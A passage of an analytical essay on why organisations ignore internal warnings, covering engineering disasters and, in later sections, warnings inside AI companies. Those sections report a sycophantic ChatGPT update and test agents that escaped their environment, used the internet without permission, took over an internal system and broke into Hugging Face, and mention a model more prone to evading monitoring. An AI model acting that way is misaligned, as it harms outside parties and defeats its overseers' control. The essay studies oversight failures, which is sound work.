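| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only nine of the 108 flagged concerns are right, so managers who look into all of them will find nothing wrong 11 times out of 12. They may start to doubt the process even though it is working well.

The remaining 892 concerns, which the process did not flag, are a harder problem. Suppose that stopping costs one five-hundredth as much as a disaster, as it did for the leaking dam. Stopping is then worthwhile only if a concern has more than a one in 500 chance of being right. A flagged concern has a one in 12 chance, so the company should stop for it if it cannot investigate further, but it should not stop for an unflagged one, which has a one in 892 chance. Yet one of those 892 concerns is right. When the disaster happens, investigators will find a clear memo,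 a manager who read it and a decision to carry on, just as they would at a careless company.

This supports Perrow's view that the important warning stands out only afterwards, but the result depends heavily on the base rate, and one in 100 was an invented number. Real figures are scarce, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* gives some for concerns brought to the agency between 2020 and 2024. The agency substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of concerns about other users of nuclear materials. With a base rate of 22 percent, the same sorting process would flag 276 out of 1,000 concerns, and 72 percent of those flagged (198) would be right.

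However, the share of substantiated concerns that would have led to an accident must be tiny. Many of these concerns were about discrimination or falsified records, and some came from the companies themselves. People who go to a regulator may also be surer of their facts than people who email a manager, so emailed concerns may be valid less often. Still, if roughly one reactor concern in five proves valid, a manager has no good reason to dismiss such concerns as noise.

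### Onagawa and the Citicorp tower

The table can also be checked against cases in which people heeded a warning. When Tohoku Electric Power planned its Onagawa nuclear plant in the late 1960s, old records and local memories suggested that past tsunamis there had been about 3 meters high. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president who sat on the company's advisory committee, wanted a much higher site and pointed to a great tsunami that hit the region in 869. The company built the plant at 14.8 meters. The 2011 earthquake lowered the ground by about a meter, and a wave about 13 meters high stopped just short of the main buildings.

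TEPCO had done the opposite at Fukushima, cutting a bluff of about 35 meters down to 10, which put the reactors on firmer ground and made it cheaper to pump seawater up to them.

Two of the seven features were present at Onagawa. The known history of the site was reassuring, and no calculation showed that the plant needed to stand nearly 15 meters above the sea. The company still listened to Hirai, who was senior and respected. He also spoke before construction began, when choosing a higher site cost much less than rebuilding a working plant would have cost TEPCO in 2008. Onagawa is famous because a great tsunami struck it, and few people would have heard of an equally careful company that built just as high on a coast where none came.

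The Citicorp tower, a 59-story skyscraper that opened in New York in 1977, stands on columns under the middle of each side instead of under its corners. In 1978 a student's question prompted its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, to check how diagonal winds would affect the frame. He calculated that they would increase the load on some braces by 40 percent. He had also recently learned that the builders had used bolted joints, which were weaker than the welded ones he had designed.

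LeMessurier concluded that a storm strong enough to bring down the tower could be expected about once every 55 years, or once every 16 years if a power cut disabled the machine that damped its swaying. He told Citicorp's executives, who quickly agreed to a repair. Welders worked at night for about two months, fixing steel plates over some 200 joints, while officials secretly prepared to evacuate the neighborhood. The public learned the full story only in 1995, from an article by Joe Morgenstern in *The New Yorker*.

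LeMessurier worked for a different company from the people who had to decide, and he had no power to close the building. But he brought them a specific calculation and a repair they could afford. Even if the chance of collapse was one in 55 per year, a single year's reduction in risk would justify the repair if it cost less than a fifty-fifth of the value of the tower and the lives in and around it.

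The repair may have been unnecessary. In 2019 researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recalculated the wind loads and concluded that diagonal winds were less of a threat than LeMessurier had thought. If they are right, one of the best-known examples of a heeded warning was a false alarm, though Citicorp was still right to act on what it knew in 1978.

### Experiments on near misses

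Researchers can avoid the selection problem by giving similar people different information and comparing their responses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one.

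In another experiment, by Dillon and Tinsley, students operated a simulated Mars rover for payoffs and had to decide whether to drive on and risk damaging its wheels. They all saw the same data on failures, but one group also got a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took more risks. Dillon and Tinsley argue that the near misses mainly changed how dangerous the choice felt, though a little more confidence might have been reasonable, since surviving a danger is weak evidence that it is small.

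This experiment is the best evidence that earlier successes make people bolder, and it fits what happened after a DC-10 survived losing its door near Windsor. However, the students made their decisions alone, about a vehicle with no crew on board. Nobody warned them, so the experiment shows how a warning might come to seem less urgent, but it doesn't show anyone ignoring one.

Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 study of NASA's records in which Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues found that staff reported fewer anomalies as missions accumulated before both shuttle disasters. The researchers think people stopped seeing the anomalies as unusual. Engineers may also have fixed some of the early problems, which would have reduced the number of reports.

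Whether an organization recognizes warnings may depend on what its leaders emphasize. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* summarizes a study coauthored by Peter Madsen. The study found that NASA recognized more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed a project's importance.

### Why junior staff stay silent

A problem that everyone accepts is also harder to report. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* draws on interviews with hospital staff, who were often unsure whether to raise a problem that had become normal where they worked. One clinician, when new to the hospital, had found its process for obtaining blood for transfusion oddly loose. After a while, the clinician said, people accepted it as the way things were done.

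Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time MBA students. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. About a third of the 40 blamed their own inexperience or low position. Thirty percent feared being labeled, for example as troublemakers, 25 percent thought speaking up would be futile, and 22.5 percent feared punishment such as losing a job or a promotion. Laws against retaliation would address the fear of punishment but would do little about the fear of being labeled or the belief that speaking up is futile.

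Of the 34 who had stayed silent, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. A manager who hears no concerns might therefore conclude that nobody is worried, even when several employees are.

These results seem to conflict with the cockpit transcripts, in which crew members spoke up before nearly every accident. But the MBA students mostly described incompetent colleagues, poor procedures and unfair pay, which are less urgent than an aircraft in trouble. The students were also volunteers from one university. They were asked whether they had ever kept quiet, so someone who raised 50 concerns and held back one would count as silent.

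Other research supports the link with low rank. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys summarized by NYU Stern, a business school, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that people who feel powerless are more likely to withhold concerns. Such caution may be realistic. According to the Center for Positive Organizations' *David Mayer and Scott DeRue in Harvard Business Review* (2016), coworkers often disapprove of lower-ranking people who speak out but tend to see higher-ranking people who do so as leaders.

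Low rank therefore seems to stop warnings before they reach anyone with authority. This would explain why low rank is common in studies of silence but nearly absent from the table, which contains only warnings that somebody voiced.

### Companies that receive more reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports from employees of more than 1,000 public US companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits, which suggests that most internal reports are not noise.

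*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the professors' figures from an earlier version of the study. When companies' use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the more active companies had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements over the following three years.

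This does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. The companies that used their reporting systems most were also more profitable and, among larger companies, had stronger governance, so good management might explain both the heavier use and the fewer lawsuits. On the other hand, companies with more misconduct should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would weaken the link between more reports and fewer lawsuits. The data came from NAVEX, which sells such systems. Most importantly for technological disasters, a lawsuit over harassment or theft is very different from an explosion.

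*Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) states that, in the same data, second-hand reports and reports with few details were especially useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told the researchers that some employees write very little at first to see whether anyone will come and talk to them. A manager who demanded proof before following up would miss what those employees were waiting to say. The Boeing engineers' questions about MCAS needed the same kind of follow-up.

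### How strong the evidence is for each feature

| Feature | Cases with it, at least partly | Best evidence from elsewhere | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier successes | 7 of 10 | Experiments on near misses | Good |
| Low rank | 4 of 10 | An experiment, surveys and interviews | Good for silence, weak for inaction |
| Reversed burden of proof | 7 of 10 | None | Fair |
| No independent power to stop | 9 of 10 | Failure rates of checked and unchecked rockets | Fair |
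| Boundary | 7 of 10 | None | Weak |
| Missing numbers | 3 of 10 | Outcomes of brief hotline reports | Weak |
| Fixed date | 3 of 10 | None | Weak |

Nobody has tested statistically whether a reversed burden of proof predicts that a warning will be ignored, but the case evidence is unusually direct. Lund's testimony about Challenger and the managers' demand that Columbia's engineers establish a "mandatory need" show how the reversal affected a decision. That is better evidence than merely finding the reversal in a case that ended badly.

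In nine cases out of ten, nobody independent had the power to stop the work. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most companies that never have a disaster probably have no such person either. The Aerospace Corporation's record with rockets is weak evidence that outside checking helps.

Organizational boundaries don't reliably predict which warnings will be ignored. A boundary clearly mattered at Babcock & Wilcox, where a question got lost between departments. But Citicorp acted on a warning from another company, while OceanGate fired an employee who had handed his report directly to its managers.

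The effect of a deadline on a warning depends on whether the deadline is for going ahead or for fixing the problem. Challenger's launch time left little time to argue about cold O-rings. At Citicorp, the approaching hurricane season gave everyone a reason to start the welding repairs at once.

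## Warnings inside AI companies, 2022 to early 2026

Most known warnings inside AI companies were not followed by a disaster. In some cases the company launched its product anyway and nothing terrible happened, in one it withdrew an update within days, and in another it dropped the plan. None of the ten cases from the DC-10 to the Titan ended in any of these ways. Nobody has investigated the AI cases as thoroughly as the Rogers Commission investigated Challenger, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous employees, lawsuits and the companies themselves.

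### Three early launches

The companies have since replaced the models involved in the three earliest cases. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. The companies' joint safety board was supposed to approve such releases first, but it had not reviewed this one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that it had run small tests without the board's prior review, and said the board had approved them afterwards. There is no sign that anyone objected beforehand, so this was more a skipped check than a rejected warning.

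Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported that one employee who tried Bard called it "a pathological liar" and another asked the company not to launch it. Google's AI risk reviewers concluded that Bard was not ready. Jen Gennai, who led the reviews, changed their assessment before it went to senior executives. Gennai said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks to the assessment, and that the executives had approved only a limited, experimental launch. The reviewers were right that Bard made things up, but its competitors did too, and no serious accident followed.

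In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o after giving its safety staff about a week to test it for catastrophic risks, according to the Washington Post. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. Others complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It later rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which its rules allowed release. The staff objected to the short testing time and had not identified a particular danger in the model, so its later safety record is weak evidence of whether they were right.

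### Leike's resignation and the right to warn

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI days after that launch. He had co-led a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

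Leike's complaint about computing power was specific enough to check. His broader complaint about priorities was closer to a general worry, and Altman could agree with it without committing to anything in particular.

The same week, Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees it would not enforce them. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, even though he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth.

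By restricting what former employees could say, these agreements could have hidden warnings like Pierson's at Boeing or Lochridge's at OceanGate for years.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two had links to Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
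- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- support open criticism;
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other routes have failed.

Six of the letter's thirteen signatories did not give their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The signatories mostly asked for ways to deliver future warnings and did not describe a particular danger that a company had ignored.

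### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

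The flattery came from the way OpenAI trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, is safe and pleases users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means the answer was bad, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them.

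Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. The main reward signal favors a frank answer, while user approval favors a flattering one.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o that each looked beneficial, and believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". To see how such changes can combine, suppose that training favors frankness when user approval makes up 20 percent of the score, but flattery when it makes up 40 percent. Two changes that each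 added 20 percent would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would produce a model that flatters users.

### Why the testers' impression lost

Before the launch, OpenAI had run automated tests and given the new version to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good, and those users seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also talked to the model in sessions they called "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

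OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It launched the update and later called this decision "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the tests and the user trial over the vibe checks.

OpenAI's two encouraging results were weak evidence about what was bothering the testers. None of the tests that OpenAI ran before launches measured sycophancy, so good results could not rule it out, just as a low injury rate at Texas City could not rule out an explosion. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. A model trained to win approval should do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good.

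But the testers' comment that something was "slightly off" barely counts as an internal warning, because it did not identify a specific danger that managers could act on. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no one explicitly raised it during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Boisjoly's warning about Challenger was more specific. Although he could not quantify the effect of cold on the O-rings, he could name the part and explain how it would fail.

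The testers also had the burden of proof. OpenAI's rules let certain safety tests block a launch, but those tests focused on harm by malicious users. No similar rule covered changes in a model's personality, so good numbers were enough to launch unless someone made a strong case for stopping.

OpenAI's managers could have delayed the update for a few days and asked the testers to work out what seemed wrong. Waiting would have done little harm, because ChatGPT already had a working model. OpenAI could reasonably say that some problems appear only when many people use a model, and that an AI update is easier to undo than a shuttle launch. But restoring the old model does not undo a rash decision that somebody made on the new model's advice. Nobody outside the company knows how often testers had similar concerns about updates that turned out well. If they raised such concerns every time, managers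 could learn very little from them.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on people's impressions, even when user trials looked good. Testers would then need less proof to make their case, but OpenAI did not promise them the power to stop a launch themselves.

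### The decision not to call the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI staff had discussed reporting her to the police eight months earlier.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and employees reviewed it. About a dozen of them discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. The Standard reported that some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI closed the account, and she opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

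It is still unclear who decided not to alert the police. Fortune (2026), drawing on the same Journal report, wrote that the group of employees made the decision itself. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that victims' families and others suing the company claim two employees reviewed the account, judged the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities.

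In September 2026, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, had overruled the investigators. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a flat denial from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon said that the investigators reported to him, that the head of global affairs played no part in the decision, and that public relations did not influence it. Nobody had proved the allegations in court as of that month (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

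This dispute matters for deciding whether OpenAI ignored the warning. If managers read the conversations and applied a written standard, as Kwon's account suggests, they considered the warning and rejected it, however badly that turned out. If they were protecting the company's image, they did not really weigh the danger the investigators described.

### For and against a referral

OpenAI said it had made no referral because the account did not meet the company's threshold. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She added that OpenAI had to protect the privacy of the vast majority of people, who use ChatGPT responsibly.

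Privacy is a serious concern because people tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else. They may also describe violence because they are writing a story, or because they are angry but do not intend to hurt anyone. OpenAI argued that too many referrals to police could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson PC represents victims, so it had no reason to overstate the company's case. Sharon Polsky, who heads the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state", BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports.

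On the other side, a call to the police does very little harm compared with eight deaths. Suppose OpenAI referred 1,000 accounts like this one, and only one user was planning an attack that would kill eight people. If the police could prevent the attack, the referrals would be worthwhile as long as each needless one did less than about 1/125 as much harm as a death. If the police had a one-in-four chance of preventing it, the limit would be about 1/500. A frightening police visit does real harm, but probably less than that in most cases. The calculation leaves out the harm to people who would stop asking ChatGPT for help because they feared being reported, which could be large.

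British Columbia, which is also suing OpenAI, claims that one phone call could have prevented the attack. Nobody can know whether it would have, because the police would have had to take the report seriously and find grounds to act months before the shooting. OpenAI has pointed out that the case also involves local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools.

A threshold that required imminent planning would exclude most attacks still eight months away. OpenAI's managers may therefore have correctly applied a mistaken rule. The rule also required reviewers to find evidence of a plan in the conversations, although the police were much better placed to look for one. Columbia's engineers similarly had to show that the wing was damaged before anyone would photograph it.

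### What changed after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had already begun revising its rule before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that mental-health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and that OpenAI could make a referral even if a user had not revealed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

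OpenAI in effect accepted the judgment of the employees who had wanted to call the police, but its managers still decide which cases to report. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it".

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). If OpenAI published the results, they could show how many similar cases it had declined to report, and therefore how unusual this one was. Solomon also discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian law and policy clinic. That would give people outside OpenAI a say in those assessments.

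Altman apologized to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

According to McIntyre, OpenAI asked a federal judge in November to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech. One plaintiff compares OpenAI to psychotherapists, who in California must protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. A company can consistently apologize for a decision and deny that the law required a different one, but if it fears lawsuits, it may be slow to explain what happened.

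OpenAI has also challenged in court an order from British Columbia's privacy office for documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 3 December, a judge ordered that the attacker's chat logs be released five days later, except for passages about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fought to keep the logs secret. They should help outsiders judge how clear the danger was in June 2025, though readers who know about the shooting will find the messages more alarming than the reviewers could have.

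### A disputed dismissal

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Ryan Beiermeister, the company's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan. OpenAI fired her in January 2026.

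OpenAI says Beiermeister discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She denies it, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. The company also said her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, TechSpot reported. The timing makes people suspicious, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI fired her for misconduct or used the allegation as a pretext to remove a critic. Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two accounts.

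OpenAI's dismissal of a senior employee who had opposed a launch could discourage others from raising concerns, even if the company's explanation is true. Her colleagues cannot check that explanation and know only that she opposed the launch and then lost her job. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 led to a similar dispute.

OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed its plan for an "Adult Mode", and employees and investors also raised concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The company's age checks mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. With 100 million underage users a week, that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access to adult conversations.

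OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Objections from staff, investors and advisors probably contributed, but OpenAI was also cutting back elsewhere. It shut down its video app, Sora, the same week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Unlike the GPT-4o testers, the opponents had a measured error rate to cite and included investors, whose money OpenAI needed.

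## OpenAI in 2026: warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion and the dismissals after it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, sometimes for hours. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They read some of Hugging Face's internal data and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

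Nobody died in the intrusion, so it was a much smaller accident than the ones at Boeing or NASA. But it is unusually well documented for an accident at an AI company, because OpenAI published an account, with dates, of what its staff had seen beforehand. Most of the other evidence comes from anonymous employees.

### What staff saw between May and July

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI released in August 2026.

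| Date | What happened | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an internal system to exchange messages with other agents, and cases of agents using the internet without permission | OpenAI has not described a response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test of hacking skills | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
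| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents made the internal system crash | On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of it, took it offline and began repairs |
| 7 July | Repairs were in place | Staff restarted the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI did not know |
| 19 and 20 July | The security tool raised another alert | Staff stopped the tests, linked the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

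Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI acknowledged that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the agents' messages or understand why they mattered. By then a team had known about the messages for nearly six weeks, and on-call staff had known for eight days. The late-May observation therefore probably failed at the third of the five steps, passing the warning up. If the team noted some odd behaviour but never described a danger, the observation failed at the step of putting the danger into words and does not count as an internal warning. In both cases, it is an example of structural secrecy.

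The alert of 27 June failed at the weighing step. The on-call staff knew that agents were using an internal system in a way nobody had intended, and they could have recommended stopping the test. OpenAI has not explained why they didn't, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff considered the danger and rejected it or ignored it. Signs of hacking may have seemed normal in a test of hacking skills, just as shuttle managers stopped treating O-ring erosion as an anomaly once they expected it.

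A pause could be justified even if a break-in was unlikely. Suppose a pause would have cost $100,000 in lost time, and a break-in at another company would have caused $20 million in damage. Pausing would have been worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was more than 1 in 200, provided staff used the time to remove the danger. It would have been hard to be 99.5 percent sure that nothing serious would follow when agents were already doing things their developers had not foreseen.

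Within two days of the crash on 4 July, the staff had closed the weaknesses they knew about, and they told the software's maker about the flaw. But they then reran the tests with agents that still tended to look for ways out. The response therefore failed at the last step, acting, because it did not remove the danger. The Coal Board had made a similar partial fix at Aberfan.

OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight is a fair excuse for the observation in May, because a large company sees a lot of odd behaviour and we hear only about the cases that mattered. It is a weaker excuse for July, because staff who had just found that agents had taken over an internal system did not need to know about Hugging Face to see that the agents were dangerous.

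### Who has checked OpenAI's account

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a full investigation of these decisions. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did, not what the staff decided. It covers 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out both the observation in May and the discovery of the break-in.

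METR has since argued that a thorough investigation would require interviewing staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. We know so much about the night before Challenger's launch because the Rogers Commission conducted interviews and held public hearings.

Politicians have also pressed OpenAI for evidence. Representative Casar's office called the company's answers to his questions insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, Axios reported. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites outside researchers who suggest that OpenAI knew by June that its agents had hijacked a German website. If they are right, OpenAI had another early sign that its agents could affect systems outside the company.

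### The emails about monitoring

Two employees warned top executives months before the intrusion, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). In emails the newspaper saw, they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

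The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. That claim rests on their anonymous accounts. The evidence for the emails is stronger because reporters read them.

This warning reached the executives, but they rejected it. As reported, their reply cited the schedule and did not address whether the monitoring was good enough, so they ignored the warning even though they answered it. The reply is also unusually direct evidence of production pressure, since few managers in the older cases gave the schedule as their reason in writing. However, the published account paraphrases the exchange, and the full emails might show that the executives also gave a technical reason.

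The employees pointed out a specific weakness that executives could have fixed, though as far as the reporting shows, they did not predict that agents would break into another company. OpenAI's own report later supported them. It found that the company had monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when staff used the models for coding, and much less in research tests like the one that went wrong.

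Better monitoring alone might not have prevented the break-in, because staff had received an alert two weeks earlier and let the test continue. The employees' concern would have helped more if it had also led executives to decide in advance which alerts should stop a test.

According to 杨, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster. A reporting channel would not have solved this problem, since the two employees had already reached the top executives.

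### Years of complaints about security

Other employees had worried for years that spies or competitors could steal OpenAI's technology. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November, cites five anonymous sources. They said staff had been complaining to senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

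One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many unrelated projects. This was specific enough for a manager to act on. OpenAI told Reuters that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and said the main one did not contain its model weights. A spokeswoman added that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments.

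These complaints also reached people with authority, who either misjudged them or failed to act on them. It is hard to say which, because OpenAI did restrict access to some work, and we do not know when it did so or how much this helped. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. Such a large change suggests that the company had previously put too little effort into security.

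In October, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised. Prosecutors also say that the engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel, which fits the complaint that staff could see too much. The charge is unproven, however, and tighter control of code would not stop someone who works in the building from planting a microphone.

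The complaints were about spies, so the July intrusion does not prove them right, just as the Lion Air crash did not prove Pierson right about Boeing's factory. But limits on what an insider can access also help contain an agent that misbehaves.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an earlier account under his own name. According to Thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says he sent the board a memo about security after a serious incident, and human resources formally warned him for it. He says OpenAI later told him that it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. If that is true, other employees had good reason to think that complaining to the board was risky.

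### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and using the research model mainly responsible for the break-in. By the end of September it had paused training its most advanced models and said it would not release one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Delays are expensive for a company in close competition, so these decisions are better evidence of a change in priorities than a promise would be.

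The company also expanded chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and looks for signs of cheating or sabotage. Serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that triggered it.

The new rule requires staff to pause a test unless they can show that nothing is wrong, whereas on 27 June a test could continue unless somebody made the case for stopping it. The alert that day was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause.

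OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company was judging its system against an incident it already understood. It also had two weeks' notice in June, so the 30-minute rule is probably more important than the monitoring, as long as staff keep following it after many false alarms.

OpenAI also promised to set out which behaviours staff must report to their superiors, and who can pause a test or approve its restart. Rules for restarting matter because the 7 July decision to restart the agents came four days before the break-in began.

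Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning stays readable and honest. In his letter, Blumenthal says OpenAI acknowledged that its Astra model would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring, and he asks why it released the model anyway. OpenAI was therefore relying more on reading its models' reasoning while releasing a model that made this safeguard weaker.

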